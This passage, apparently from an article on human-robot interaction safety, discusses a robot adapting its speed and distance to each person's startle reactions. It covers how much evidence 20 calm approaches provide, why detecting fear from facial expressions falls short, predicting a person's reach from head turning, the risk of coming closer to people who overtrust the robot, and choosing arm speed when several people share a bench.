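A robot could avoid some of these compromises by adjusting to each person. It makes more sense to start cautiously with everyone and adjust as each person's reactions become known than to rely on age or sex. In the studies that Hamad and colleagues review, habituation significantly affected how often a robot startled people, but gender, age, profession and anxiety about technology did not.

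This can happen quickly. If someone's startle rate were 14%, the probability of 20 calm approaches would be $0.86^{20}$, or about 5%. So after 20 calm approaches, the robot has fairly good evidence that it startles this person less than 14% of the time, but almost no evidence about an injury rate of a few per million hours. A person's calm can therefore justify relaxing their alarm limit, but not the injury limit. The Expectable Motion Unit already works this way, because the arm always takes the lower of the two speeds.

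Reading people's reactions is harder than counting obvious flinches. In *Motion Planning Combines Psychological Safety and Motion Prediction*, Ling, Liu and Tian (2020) made a robot arm slow down when a camera detected an unusual facial expression. Their system recognises happiness, sadness and surprise, but not fear. The passengers van Elburg and colleagues studied mostly kept a neutral face or smiled during a frightening stop, so this robot would probably miss much of the alarm it is meant to detect.

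Their other signal, head turning, looks more useful. People tend to turn their heads before they reach, so Ling and colleagues had ten volunteers turn 20 times each and fitted a line that predicts how far the arm will move based on how far the head has turned. The robot uses the prediction to keep clear of the hand. This serves physical safety directly and doesn't require estimating how anyone feels.

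Adaptation can also be unsafe when it works as intended. A robot that comes closer to people who seem calm will come closest to those who overtrust it, and they are the least ready to move away. A fitted measure of tolerance can also mislead the robot, as the exponent $\rho$ would have done with the casualties in the evacuation study. Before coming closer, the robot should therefore check that the person seems calm, is watching it, and has room to step back.

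When several people share a bench, the robot has to satisfy all of their limits. If a veteran is comfortable with an arm speed of 0.25 metres per second and a newcomer with 0.10, the arm should move at 0.10 while the newcomer is within reach and speed up again after they leave.
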